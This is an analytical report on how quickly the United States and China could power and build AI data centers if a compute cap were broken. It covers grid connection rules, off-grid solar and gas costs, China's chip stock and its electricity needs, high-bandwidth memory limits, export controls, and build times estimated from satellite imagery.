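The 98 GW is still an upper estimate of what developers could connect quickly. Norris and colleagues did not model the transmission network, so a region may have spare capacity in their estimate even though the line to a particular site is full. They also assume that the plants that met past peaks will be available again, but some have since closed. New customers have also taken some of the spare capacity.

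Grid rules are another obstacle. Grid operators have traditionally assumed that a data center will run at full power on the hottest afternoon and required enough capacity for that. This has begun to change. In 2025, the Southwest Power Pool, the grid operator for much of the central plains, approved a faster route to connection for customers that accept cuts during emergencies. Texas now has a similar option that lets a data center connect before the utility finishes all of the upgrades, provided ERCOT can reduce the site's consumption when local lines are overloaded. Another Texas option lets customers with their own generation request less capacity from the grid.

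Such changes can be hard to make. PJM proposed to curtail large consumers that did not bring matching new generation, but FERC rejected most of the plan in October 2026. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* that the commission found the plan intruded on states' powers and appeared discriminatory. In June, the commission had ordered six grid operators to justify or change their rules for large customers. FERC (2026) suggests defining these customers as new commercial or industrial sites with a peak load of at least 50 MW. Majkut and colleagues compared the six operators' existing rules with each of FERC's five goals and judged that the rules plausibly met the goal in only 6 of 30 cases. They expect the reforms to take several years.

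### Building power at the data center

Many developers have stopped waiting and are building behind-the-meter power. The research firm SemiAnalysis forecasts that more than 40 GW of data centers will use it, and another firm, Halcyon, has identified 28 GW of gas plants under development for this purpose, according to Majkut and colleagues. Some of these plants will never open. Most data centers with their own generation also want a grid connection eventually, because grid power is usually cheaper and a site with a single plant would lose power if that plant failed.

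Newkirk and colleagues calculate when the extra cost is worth paying. They compare four ways to power a data center at 4,317 locations in the continental United States: the grid, a gas plant with diesel backup, and two kinds of solar and battery system. One solar system converts its output to alternating current, which the grid carries. The other avoids the cost and losses of conversion by staying on direct current, which panels produce and chips use.

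The calculation has three steps. The researchers first estimate the site's demand hour by hour, using measurements of H100 servers during training and local weather for the cooling. For each off-grid source they then look for the cheapest design that meets the full demand in at least 99 percent of hours. Finally they add the value of the computing that the owner loses while waiting for power, at the rental price of $2.40 per chip-hour:

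speed-adjusted cost = (construction and running costs + value of lost computing) ÷ energy delivered

The model discounts all three quantities at 7 percent a year, so later costs and later electricity count for less. Solar takes 24 months to permit and build in the model. A gas plant takes about four years, with three for the turbine and one for the work that has to wait for it. The grid takes two and a half to five years, depending on the state.

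The grid is generally the cheapest choice, but counting the value of lost time makes solar on direct current cheaper in most places, even though its electricity costs several times as much.

| Cheapest source after adjusting for speed | Gas plant takes 4 years | Gas plant takes 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Solar and batteries on direct current | 85% of locations | 56% |
| Gas plant | Almost none | 35% |
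| Grid | 15% | 9% |

A rough calculation shows why. A site with 100,000 H100s loses $2.1 billion of computing for each year it waits for a grid connection. At the West Texas and Houston prices above, off-grid solar would add about $190 million a year to the electricity bill, so opening one year earlier would pay for about 11 years of that added cost. The grid is still the better choice in places such as East Texas and Georgia, where the modeled wait is only three years and industrial power costs less than 6 cents per kilowatt-hour.

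The cost of off-grid solar depends more on the worst run of cloudy days than on total sunlight over the year, because the batteries have to last through those days. A dry site in Colorado and a foggy one in northern California get about the same sunlight in a year, but off-grid solar costs 21 cents per kilowatt-hour at the Colorado site and 61 cents at the California one. The cost of gas power depends little on the weather but falls steeply as plants get larger. A small gas plant of 10 to 20 MW produces power for 25 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour.

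The size of solar's lead is uncertain. The researchers had no good data on how long consumers wait to connect to the grid, so they used the time that power plants spent in the queue between 2018 and 2023. Some of the direct-current equipment is not yet on sale at this scale. The researchers also assume that developers can acquire thousands of acres without delay.

Valuing lost time at the chips' full rent is a bigger problem when the developer is a company. A developer that expects to wait four years for power would normally put off buying the chips, and would then lose only the profit on them. The median break-even price between solar and the grid is $1.61 per chip-hour, so if a company's profit were below that, the grid would be the better choice in about half of the locations. The full rent is a better measure for an owner whose chips are already sitting in a warehouse.

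The model also leaves out the method xAI used in Memphis. Rented turbines, reciprocating engines and fuel cells can be much quicker to obtain than a large new turbine, though supplies are limited and some produce more expensive power. This helps explain why so many real projects use gas while the model favors solar. A developer in a hurry often does best to start with small gas generators, use whatever the grid can supply in the meantime, and get the full connection later.

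### New sites and chips that already have power

Almost all of these delays affect new sites, so they mainly hurt companies that keep expanding. If the American government broke a compute cap, it could start with the chips in working data centers, which the queue wouldn't delay.

That holds only if the agreement leaves the chips where they are. If it requires owners to move them to licensed sites, some of those sites may need new connections, but the wait would come before the cap took full effect, not during a breakout. If it requires owners to switch the chips off, the physical connection would remain unless inspectors had the transformers removed, but generators built for the data centers might close.

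Contracts would also affect how quickly idle data centers could restart. AEP Ohio, a utility that serves many data centers, requires new ones to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. An owner with idle chips would want to get out of such a contract, and the utility would want to sell the capacity to someone else. A government that wanted to keep a quick restart possible could pay to keep the connections reserved.

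A compute cap would also change the waiting times. Most of the new grid connections that developers want in Texas are for data centers, and the same boom has filled the order books for turbines and transformers. If the cap stopped large AI projects, many developers would cancel their equipment orders and connection requests, freeing equipment and grid capacity. Waits during a breakout several years into an agreement would probably be shorter than in 2026, unless manufacturers had already cut production to match the lower demand.

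### What emergency powers could speed up

The quickest way to find power for a new large customer is for others to use less, according to Works in Progress. Americans did this in the 1973 energy crisis, when the National Christmas Tree had a single light. Voluntary savings tend to fade, but utilities also have contracts with factories and other large users that accept interruptions in exchange for a lower price. A million H100s need 1.8 GW, about a quarter of 1 percent of the record US peak of around 759 GW, set in July 2025. Saving that much would be easy nationally, but the cuts would have to be in the right place, since power saved in Florida cannot relieve a transmission line in Virginia that is at capacity.

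Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act allows the secretary of energy to order power plants to run and utilities to make temporary connections in an emergency. The law counts a sudden increase in demand as an emergency. An order that conflicts with environmental rules can last up to 90 days, and the secretary can renew it. The Department of Energy has used this power repeatedly since May 2025 to keep old plants open past their closing dates. During a winter storm in January 2026, the department let grid operators call on backup generators at data centers and other large sites.

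Such an order could remove several of the steps described above. The government could tell a utility to connect a site before finishing the study, accept a thinner reserve margin, and cut the site off when power is shortest. It could also let the site run its diesel generators for longer than its air permit allows. A large data center usually has enough generators to carry its full load but only a day or two of fuel, so it would need steady deliveries by tanker truck.

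Equipment is harder to speed up. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that Congress renews periodically, lets the president require manufacturers to fill certain orders before others. The government could use it to claim a turbine about to leave the factory for another customer, or a transformer if the voltage and size were suitable. But the law can't make a factory build a new one in weeks, and the original customer would have to wait longer.

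An emergency program would help new transmission lines least. The government could shorten reviews and override some objections, but crews would still have to build the lines. The program would therefore do best at sites that already have a strong grid connection, such as Bitcoin mines, factories that could close for a while, and retired power plants whose substations are still in place. It could put chips in temporary buildings there and add rented generators where the grid couldn't supply enough power.

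Legal authority would not guarantee speed, because owners and states could challenge the orders in court. FERC's rejection of PJM's plan shows how strongly states defend their control over local connections in normal times.

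## How many AI chips China has and how much power they need

China has more spare electricity than its AI chips can use, whereas some American companies have had more chips than they could power. At the start of 2026, the AI chips on Chinese territory were equal to about 2 million H100s. Running all of them at full speed would take 5 to 6 GW, which Chinese power plants can spare on almost any evening of the year.

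### What is in the stock

Nobody publishes a full count of China's AI chips, so the table adds up separate estimates for each way China has obtained them, through the end of 2025.

| Where the chips came from | Best estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Chinese chip companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
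| Total in China | about 2 million | about 1.5 to 3 million |

The smuggling estimate is from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The other two are from part 1 of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* The range for the total assumes that the errors in the three estimates are independent.

Legal imports are the easiest to count because Nvidia and its competitor AMD publish their accounts. After 2022, both companies designed chips for China that stayed within American limits. The best-selling of these was Nvidia's H20. China bought almost 1.5 million of them, but each has only about 15 percent of an H100's speed, so together they equal 224,000 H100e. The H20 has fast memory and is good at running finished models, but few developers would choose it for training. It accounts for nearly half of China's legal imports, measured in H100e.

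Huawei is by far the largest producer among the Chinese companies. It had made about 600,000 Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the stronger 910C, which together equal 700,000 H100e. Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and several smaller firms account for the other 200,000. These figures use rated speeds, which overstate the performance of Huawei's chips. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C performs about 60 percent as well as an H100, compared with 77 percent by rated speed. Using the lower figure would cut the total by about 110,000 H100e.

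Huawei's software is also a problem. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. A state that relied on Ascend chips for a forbidden training run would risk the same trouble.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, but Epoch's totals for Chinese owners leave out smuggled chips. If the table is right, Nvidia's chips still make up a little over half of the stock.

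### How researchers estimate smuggling

Epoch estimates chip smuggling at both the exporting and receiving ends. For the exporting end, it collected allegations from indictments and press investigations, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100e. Two cases make up most of that total. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Press reports suggest that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centers than it had imported.

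Epoch reduces this total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. It guesses that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade, but considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. Its median estimate is 530,000 H100e.

At the Chinese end, Epoch multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. With an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, this method gives 700,000 H100e. Combining the two estimates gives 660,000, about a third of China's stock. Both rely on some of the same press reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

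Trade records provide some further evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would pay for roughly 180,000 H100e. ChinaTalk's estimate of all smuggling, 452,000 H100e, is lower than Epoch's, mainly because it assumes that fewer of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newest.

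### Checks on the total

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to chips equivalent to 2.8 million H100s (H100e), including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. The first half of the article reaches this total by counting chips, and the second half by estimating how much computing China does. Chinese AI services use as much computing as 237,000 H100s running around the clock. Since the chips that serve users are in use only about 55 percent of the time, the services need 431,000 H100e. Training adds 128,000. The article then assumes that only 20 percent of all the chips China has access to are working at a given moment, which brings the total to 2.8 million.

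The match is probably a coincidence. The calculation allows for idle time at 55 percent and again at 20 percent, so it counts some of it twice. If the 20 percent is right, the correct starting point is the average number of chips in use, which is about 270,000 H100e when training is spread over the year. That gives a total of 1.4 million. The 20 percent is a guess, and ChinaTalk gives a range of 10 to 30 percent.

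Customs data give a better check. Epoch uses them to estimate that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The world had about 20 million H100e in early 2026, so China's share would be about 2 million. This figure is rough because the world's stock has grown fast since then and the customs estimate covers part of that growth. The Chinese government's figure for June 2026 also works out at 2.2 million H100e, but it may leave out smuggled chips, which owners have good reason not to report.

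Goujon and colleagues quote an older Epoch figure that put China's share at 15 percent in April 2025. It came from a survey of large computing clusters, so the difference from the newer figure does not show that China's share has fallen.

One American data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 1.2 million H100e of computing power, more than half of what all of China had at the start of 2026. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent as much as Colossus 2. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of the chips it makes for Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

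China's stock has grown too. Epoch expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100e in 2026, which would bring the total close to 3 million by the end of the year, not counting other Chinese chipmakers and new smuggling. Some of these chips will still be in transit or in boxes. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates that chips start operating weeks or months after delivery.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

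ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent another million H100e abroad (range: 600,000 to 1.8 million). Much of this capacity is in Southeast Asia. The largest uncertainty is the size of a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

Rented chips help Chinese companies compete, but they would be of little use in a breakout at home. They are in other countries and often belong to foreign firms. If China broke a compute cap, the owner could lock out its Chinese customers, or the host government could cut the building's power, within hours of finding out. China's spare electricity can't power these chips either.

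A large training run could use these rented chips at a single site in Malaysia, because the chips would exchange data inside the building and the Chinese operators could supervise the run from home. ChinaTalk discounts the chips for a different reason, that the delay on long-distance links makes them unsuitable for large runs, but this is not convincing for a single site. A secret run on rented chips is therefore a real possibility, but inspectors in the host country would have to detect and stop it.

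Chinese companies may also rent fewer chips in the future. Since November 19, 2026, the United States has required a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

### More power for the same computation

Chinese chips need more electricity than the best American ones to do the same work. The usual comparison is between two systems that join many chips into one machine. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks and can perform 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 chips in a single rack and performs about 180 quadrillion. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, calculate that Huawei's system draws 4.1 times as much power. For each operation, the difference is:

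4.1 ÷ (300 ÷ 180) ≈ 2.5

Each Ascend chip is only about a third as fast as one of Nvidia's, so Huawei makes up the difference by connecting five times as many. It links them with 6,912 optical transceivers, which use power to convert electrical signals to light and back, while Nvidia mostly uses copper cable inside its rack.

The gap is smaller compared with the H100, which is older and less efficient than the GB200. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site has 81,000 H100e and 170 MW of IT power, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. A cluster of actual H100s needs about 1.5 kilowatts per chip.

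Huawei can accept its chips' lower efficiency because electricity costs little compared with the equipment. Epoch estimates that Horinger cost $6.4 billion, or $79,000 per H100e. With cooling included, each H100e uses about 23,000 kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost $1,150 at 5 US cents per kilowatt-hour, the price that Zhongwei in the northwest hopes to offer. Matching Nvidia's efficiency would save roughly $700 a year per H100e, less than 1% of the equipment's cost. Patel and colleagues argue that China has plenty of power but lacks silicon, so Huawei's engineers could design for speed with little regard for power use.

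Cheap electricity also makes it worthwhile to keep old chips running. An American company that is short of power may replace its A100s with newer chips, whereas a Chinese company can run both.

Extra electricity can't make up for a shortage of chips. Once a chip has enough power to run at its top speed, supplying more doesn't make it faster. Operators can push a chip slightly past its rated speed, but this gains a few percent at best and causes more heat and more failures. Building twice as many inefficient chips would add computing power, but each one needs processors and memory that China has trouble making.

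### What the whole fleet draws

The power needed for China's entire stock follows from three numbers:

total power = number of H100e × IT power per H100e × PUE

At Horinger's 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, 2 million H100e need 4.2 GW of IT power. Cooling and electrical losses raise the total to 5.0 GW at a PUE of 1.2 and 5.9 GW at 1.4.

China's whole fleet of AI chips would use a little over 0.1 percent of the country's nameplate generating capacity, which was 4,160 GW in October 2026. On a bad evening, when firm capacity falls to about 1,640 GW, the fleet would use about 0.3 percent of that. At the 2025 rate of construction, China adds 5.5 GW of firm capacity, enough to power the fleet, every 16 days.

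Horinger's ratio does not fit every chip China has. Epoch's rule of thumb is that a data center draws about twice the rated power of its AI chips. China's 1.5 million H20s are rated at 400 watts each, so they would need 1.2 GW, or more than 5 kilowatts per H100e. The smuggled chips are mostly H100s and newer Nvidia models, which need only a little over 1 kilowatt per H100e. The ratio therefore understates the power the H20s need and overstates the power the smuggled chips need, and these errors largely cancel out.

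Huawei's next chips may be less power-efficient. Huawei made the Ascend 950's processors smaller than the 910C's to get more working chips from each silicon wafer, and the new chip has only about half the speed of an H100. Epoch expects a planned building at Horinger to need about 135 MW for 37,000 H100e of these chips, or 3.6 kilowatts per H100e. The table shows how much the estimate changes with the assumptions, using a PUE of 1.3 throughout.

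| Case | H100e | IT power per H100e | Total power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small stock, as efficient as H100s | 1.5 million | 1.5 kW | 2.9 GW |
| Central estimate | 2 million | 2.1 kW | 5.5 GW |
| Large stock | 3 million | 2.1 kW | 8.2 GW |
| Every chip as inefficient as the Ascend 950 | 2 million | 3.6 kW | 9.4 GW |
| Large stock, every chip that inefficient | 3 million | 3.6 kW | 14.0 GW |

Even the most demanding case would use well under half of the 37 GW that China would have spare on a bad evening. Much of that load is already on the grid, since the 19 to 22 GW that Chinese data centers of all kinds drew on average in 2025 includes the AI chips then in service. In a breakout, the grid would only have to supply the extra power needed to run those chips at full speed, beyond their normal draw, plus the power for any chips that had been switched off or in storage.

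In the central case, each H100e needs about 2.7 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. A supply of 1 GW would run about 370,000 H100e, 3 GW would run 1.1 million, and 5.5 GW would run all 2 million. A supply of 50 GW, or even the 280 GW that Rhodium thinks China could provide to data centers by 2030, would not finish the training run any sooner, because there would be no more chips to run.

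### Memory is the tightest limit on new chips

For power to matter more, China would need many more chips. Making the processors is difficult but no longer the main obstacle. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, could process about 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and should reach 80,000 in 2027, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. A quarter to a third of that capacity would be enough to make millions of Ascend processors a month.

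Goujon and colleagues are more cautious. They calculate that if few of the processors China made in 2027 worked, and Huawei's AI chips got a quarter of the country's advanced capacity, there would be enough for 1.2 million Ascend chips. If half of the processors worked and Huawei's AI chips got half of the capacity, there would be enough for over 6 million. At the speed of the Ascend 950, that is 0.6 to 3 million H100e. These figures count only processors, each of which needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to become a finished chip of the usual kind.

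HBM is a stack of memory chips placed right beside the processor so that data can move quickly between them. Without it, a fast processor spends much of its time waiting for data. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make about 85 percent of the world's supply, and the American company Micron makes the rest. The United States banned sales of HBM to China in December 2024. Huawei had stockpiled 13 million stacks by then, enough for about 1.6 million of its 910C chips, but Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

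Epoch forecasts 1.5 million Huawei Ascend chips for 2026. It expects half to use a slower type of memory that is common in phones. Another 430,000 would use the last of the stockpiled HBM or HBM smuggled in 2025, and 80,000 would use newly smuggled HBM. Only 240,000 would use HBM from Chinese factories.

Even that last number may be too high. In August 2026, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the country's largest memory maker, was producing an advanced type of HBM in small quantities. Mass production could begin in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. In late November, *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) found that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping chips with HBM from a supplier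 it did not name. Either Chinese companies are making more HBM than they disclose, or Huawei is getting it from elsewhere.

Epoch estimates that if Huawei had to rely entirely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), it could produce the equivalent of about 1 million H100s a year by 2028, around 1 percent of Nvidia's output. Smuggled HBM could raise that number, but obtaining ten times as much as Chinese factories supply would cost more than $40 billion in 2028, and Epoch considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

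Production could grow much faster after that. In Epoch's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030 alone. This requires Chinese factories to start 2 million memory wafers a month and devote 30 percent of them to HBM, but other forecasts put total capacity at 1.4 million. Huawei has also brought its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, forward by three quarters to early 2027, according to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. The earlier date will help little if Huawei can't get memory for the chip.

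New production would contribute little to a one-year breakout. Epoch assumes five months pass between the start of work on a memory wafer and a finished Ascend chip, so a factory that expanded on the day China decided to break out would deliver no extra chips until almost halfway through the year. By then it would probably also have lost its foreign suppliers.

### What the export rules allow

American export rules could change the number of AI chips in China faster than Huawei's production can. In October 2022, the United States banned sales to China of AI chips as capable as Nvidia's A100, and it tightened the limits a year later. Nvidia made the H20 in response to the stricter rules. The United States restricted the H20 too in April 2025 and relented in July, but by then Beijing was discouraging companies from buying it.

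On December 8, 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own chipmakers could produce annually until 2028 or 2029. The H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so a sale on that scale would have more than doubled China's stock of computing power while adding only about 6 GW to electricity demand.

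Sales on that scale looked unlikely in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, American regulators require Chinese buyers to use their H200s inside China, while Beijing has told its technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware mainly for their operations abroad. A company can hardly meet both demands. Nvidia told investors that it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data center market and left the country out of its forecasts.

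Congress may tighten the rules on manufacturing equipment. The MATCH Act, which lawmakers have considered adding to the year-end defense bill, would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies from servicing restricted machines in Chinese chip factories or selling spare parts for them. Foreign companies still supply about three-quarters of the chipmaking equipment that China buys. Goujon and colleagues warn that without maintenance the advanced machines would gradually degrade and eventually fail. If China broke a compute cap, other governments would probably impose similar restrictions immediately. Chips already in Chinese data centers would keep running, but the forecasts for new chips would no longer hold.

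### How large the fleet would have to be

Electricity would start to matter when the chips needed more power than the grid could spare on its worst evenings. The 37 GW available on a bad evening in 2026 could run another 14 million H100e at 2.7 kilowatts each, about seven times the stock at the start of the year. If all the new chips were as inefficient as the Ascend 950, the limit would be about 8 million. Reaching Rhodium's 280 GW would take roughly 100 million H100e at Horinger's efficiency.

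The government could work around these limits by closing factories or pausing the training run for a few hours on the worst evenings.

Two projections show how soon China might reach that point. Both start with 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, add Epoch's forecasts of Huawei's output for 2026 and 2028, and assume half a million for 2027. In the slower projection, Huawei's output stays at 1 million a year after 2028. The faster one assumes 4 million in 2029 and 15 million in 2030, the middle of Epoch's optimistic range. Neither includes other Chinese chipmakers, new imports or smuggling, or subtracts chips that wear out.

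| | Fleet at end of 2030 | Power at 2.7 kW per H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Output stays at 1 million a year | 6.4 million H100e | 17 GW |
| Epoch's optimistic case for 2030 | 23 million H100e | 63 GW |

The slower projection never comes close to the limit. In the faster one, power could be scarce on a bad evening by 2030 if the grid's margin is no larger than it is now. But the Chinese government already expects computing to use an average of 91 GW that year, and Huawei's later chips should need less power per H100e than the ones at Horinger. A compute cap could also stop the growth, since the MIRI draft would let its governing council limit AI chip production.

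Suitable buildings would run out much sooner than electricity. If only a tenth of China's empty racks suit a large training cluster, that tenth has room for a few hundred thousand H100e, less than Huawei makes in a year. Most of the chips China adds will therefore need new data halls.

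## How long AI data centers have taken to build in both countries

Developers in both China and the United States have taken about 15 to 20 months to open the first part of a large AI data center when starting from bare ground. One American site opened in about four months and another in about eight, but both started with an existing building. The American sites have been much larger than the Chinese ones, even though new American data centers wait an average of four years for grid power.

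Most of these dates come from Epoch AI, which combines satellite images with permits and company statements. Its database covered 99 AI data centers in late November 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the database covers roughly 46 percent of the world's AI computing power, and most of the sites are American.

### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI sites in China. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) reports that builders demolished villages to make room for data centers there. The table gives Epoch AI's timeline for the campus, and the last two rows are forecasts.

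| Date | State of the campus | H100e | IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Land clearing begins | 0 | 0 |
| February 2025 | Building 1 complete outside, Building 4 complete except for some cooling towers | 0 | 0 |
| June 2025 | Building 1 running | 19,000 | 42 |
| March 2026 | Building 4 has its cooling towers but is not in full operation | 19,000 | 42 |
| May 2026 | Building 4 running | 41,000 | 87 |
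| August 2026 | Building 5 running | 81,000 | 170 |
| December 2026 | Building 2 running | 104,000 | 216 |
| February 2028 | Building 6 running | 141,000 | 351 |

The first building was running 20 months after land clearing began, and the campus reached 170 MW after 34 months. On average, a building has taken about two years from the start of work on its outer shell to nearly full operation. A similar building at Huawei's campus in Wuhu, in eastern China, took an estimated 550 days, or 18 months.

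Horinger had 7 percent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in early November, according to Epoch AI, or 5.5 percent using the late-November figures for Colossus 2. Its share of Colossus 2's IT power is higher, at about 14 percent, because Huawei's chips do less computing per megawatt. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

### How satellite images become estimates

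The cooling equipment outside a data center has to match the heat from the chips inside, so it gives a rough idea of how much power they can draw. Epoch AI's researchers count the cooling units in a high-resolution image and measure their fans. They estimate how much heat each unit can remove from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products, and then calculate:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

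The overhead is somewhat above 1 because the cooling equipment also has to remove heat from lights and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, the researchers saw seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow through the towers listed in a site permit implies a capacity of 212 MW.

The next step converts power into chips. For most chips that Nvidia did not make, the formula is:

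number of chips = IT power ÷ (rated power of one chip × 1.74)

The 1.74 allows for the ordinary processors, network equipment and other hardware that each AI chip needs. For Horinger, the result is about 112,000 Ascend chips, which the researchers convert to 81,000 H100e.

The Epoch AI estimate for Horinger counts only 76 percent of the campus's capacity, which also assumes that the share of racks in use there matches the share reported for the surrounding district. Cottier and Bye give the campus up to 286 MW of IT power for AI. That is probably the figure for four buildings with every rack in use, since 76 percent of it is almost exactly the 216 MW forecast for December.

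These estimates could be badly wrong, because the real cooling capacity could be half or twice what the Epoch AI model predicts, depending on fan speed. So far, the model's results have fallen between 77 and 118 percent of figures from other evidence, and the researchers believe that 80 percent of their power estimates are within a factor of 1.4. For Horinger, that would mean a range of 120 to 240 MW. But the researchers adjusted the model to fit some of the same evidence, so its errors at new sites may be larger.

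Computing power is harder to estimate than electricity, because the cooling equipment doesn't show which chips are inside. According to *AI data centers updates*, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Huawei's Wuhu campus from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e on November 6, 2026, after concluding that many of the chips were slower models, including Nvidia's H20. Its estimate of the campus's electricity use barely changed. The same day, it cut its estimate for Horinger only from 89,000 to 81,000 H100e.

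The opening dates are also uncertain, by up to a few months. Epoch AI had only seven high-resolution images of Horinger, covering almost three years of construction. Building 5 was unfinished in the May 2026 image and running in August, so it could have started at any time between them. The researchers could tell it was running because the cooling fans had colored smears on them. A satellite records each color at a slightly different moment, so a turning blade appears in several places. Turning fans show that a building is in use, but not how many of its racks are full.

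Permits and company filings help check the images, mostly at American sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns against relying on such documents alone and suggests using satellite images to help monitor future AI agreements.

### Four American sites and three Chinese ones

The times in this table run from the first visible work on the site to the opening of the first building or cluster.

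| Site | Work began | Time to first operation | IT power at opening | Latest size | Power source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | April 2024 | Under 4 months | 35 MW | 340 MW, 276,000 H100e | Gas turbines and grid |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | February 2025 | Under 8 months | 239 MW | 1,246 MW, 1,475,000 H100e | Gas turbines and batteries |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | May 2024 | 16 months | 103 MW | 824 MW, 1,019,000 H100e | Grid and gas turbines |
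| New Carlisle, Indiana | February 2024 | 16 months | 398 MW | 1,037 MW, 818,000 H100e | Probably grid |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | October 2023 | 20 months | 42 MW | 170 MW, 81,000 H100e | Probably grid |
| VNET Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | March 2024 | 15 months | 38 MW | 221 MW, 123,000 H100e | Probably grid |
| Alibaba Zhangbei, Hebei | May 2024 | 16 months | 85 MW | 169 MW, 32,000 H100e | Grid |

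"Probably grid" means that the record of the site mentions no power plant of its own.

Colossus 1 is the fastest case by far. Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, converted a disused Electrolux appliance factory, so the walls and roof were already there. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, work began on April 24, 2024, the first 25,000 H100e were running on August 11, and the site had 100,000 by September 2, 131 days after work began. Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10* gives 122 days. This is probably the four-month build on which Finke bases the recommended notice period for leaving an agreement. A country with no suitable building would need longer.

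Colossus 1, which opened mainly on gas turbines, now has 300 MW from the grid and about 198 MW of its own generation, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*. Building the site quickly caused problems later. In autumn 2025, the company replaced some of the original chillers with cooling towers while a third substation was still unfinished, and Epoch AI estimates the site lost about a quarter of its computing power for seven weeks.

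At Colossus 2, workers began clearing land next to another existing building in February 2025. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* describes a September 8 image showing enough chillers installed for 200 MW, but several turbines not fully connected. By October 19, the turbines looked connected and the first 278,000 H100e were running. Electricity may therefore have arrived last, but the delay was only weeks. The company put the turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. The turbines and batteries now provide about 1.3 GW.

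Abilene, which Oracle equips for OpenAI, also had a head start on power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* notes that the site has had a 200 MW substation since 2022, two years before land clearing began. The developer, Crusoe, finished 360 MW of gas generation there in January 2026, according to Cleanview, and a substation for another gigawatt looked complete by July.

The measured build time for Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, which Anthropic uses, depends heavily on the starting date. Land clearing began in February 2024 and seven buildings were running by June 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025) counts from September 2024 and reports that seven buildings were running within seven months. The June date is inferred from how long the roofs had been finished. Amazon confirmed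 in October that about 500,000 of its chips were working there.

The Chinese dates rely on similar inferences. VNET, a data center company, opened its first building at Ulanqab in about July 2025 and three more by December. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates these dates by adding three months to when each building looked complete. VNET may have built the campus for ByteDance. At Zhangbei, northwest of Beijing, Alibaba had three buildings with power and cooling in September 2025. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* describes part of the later work as an upgrade with new chillers, so some of the buildings may be older.

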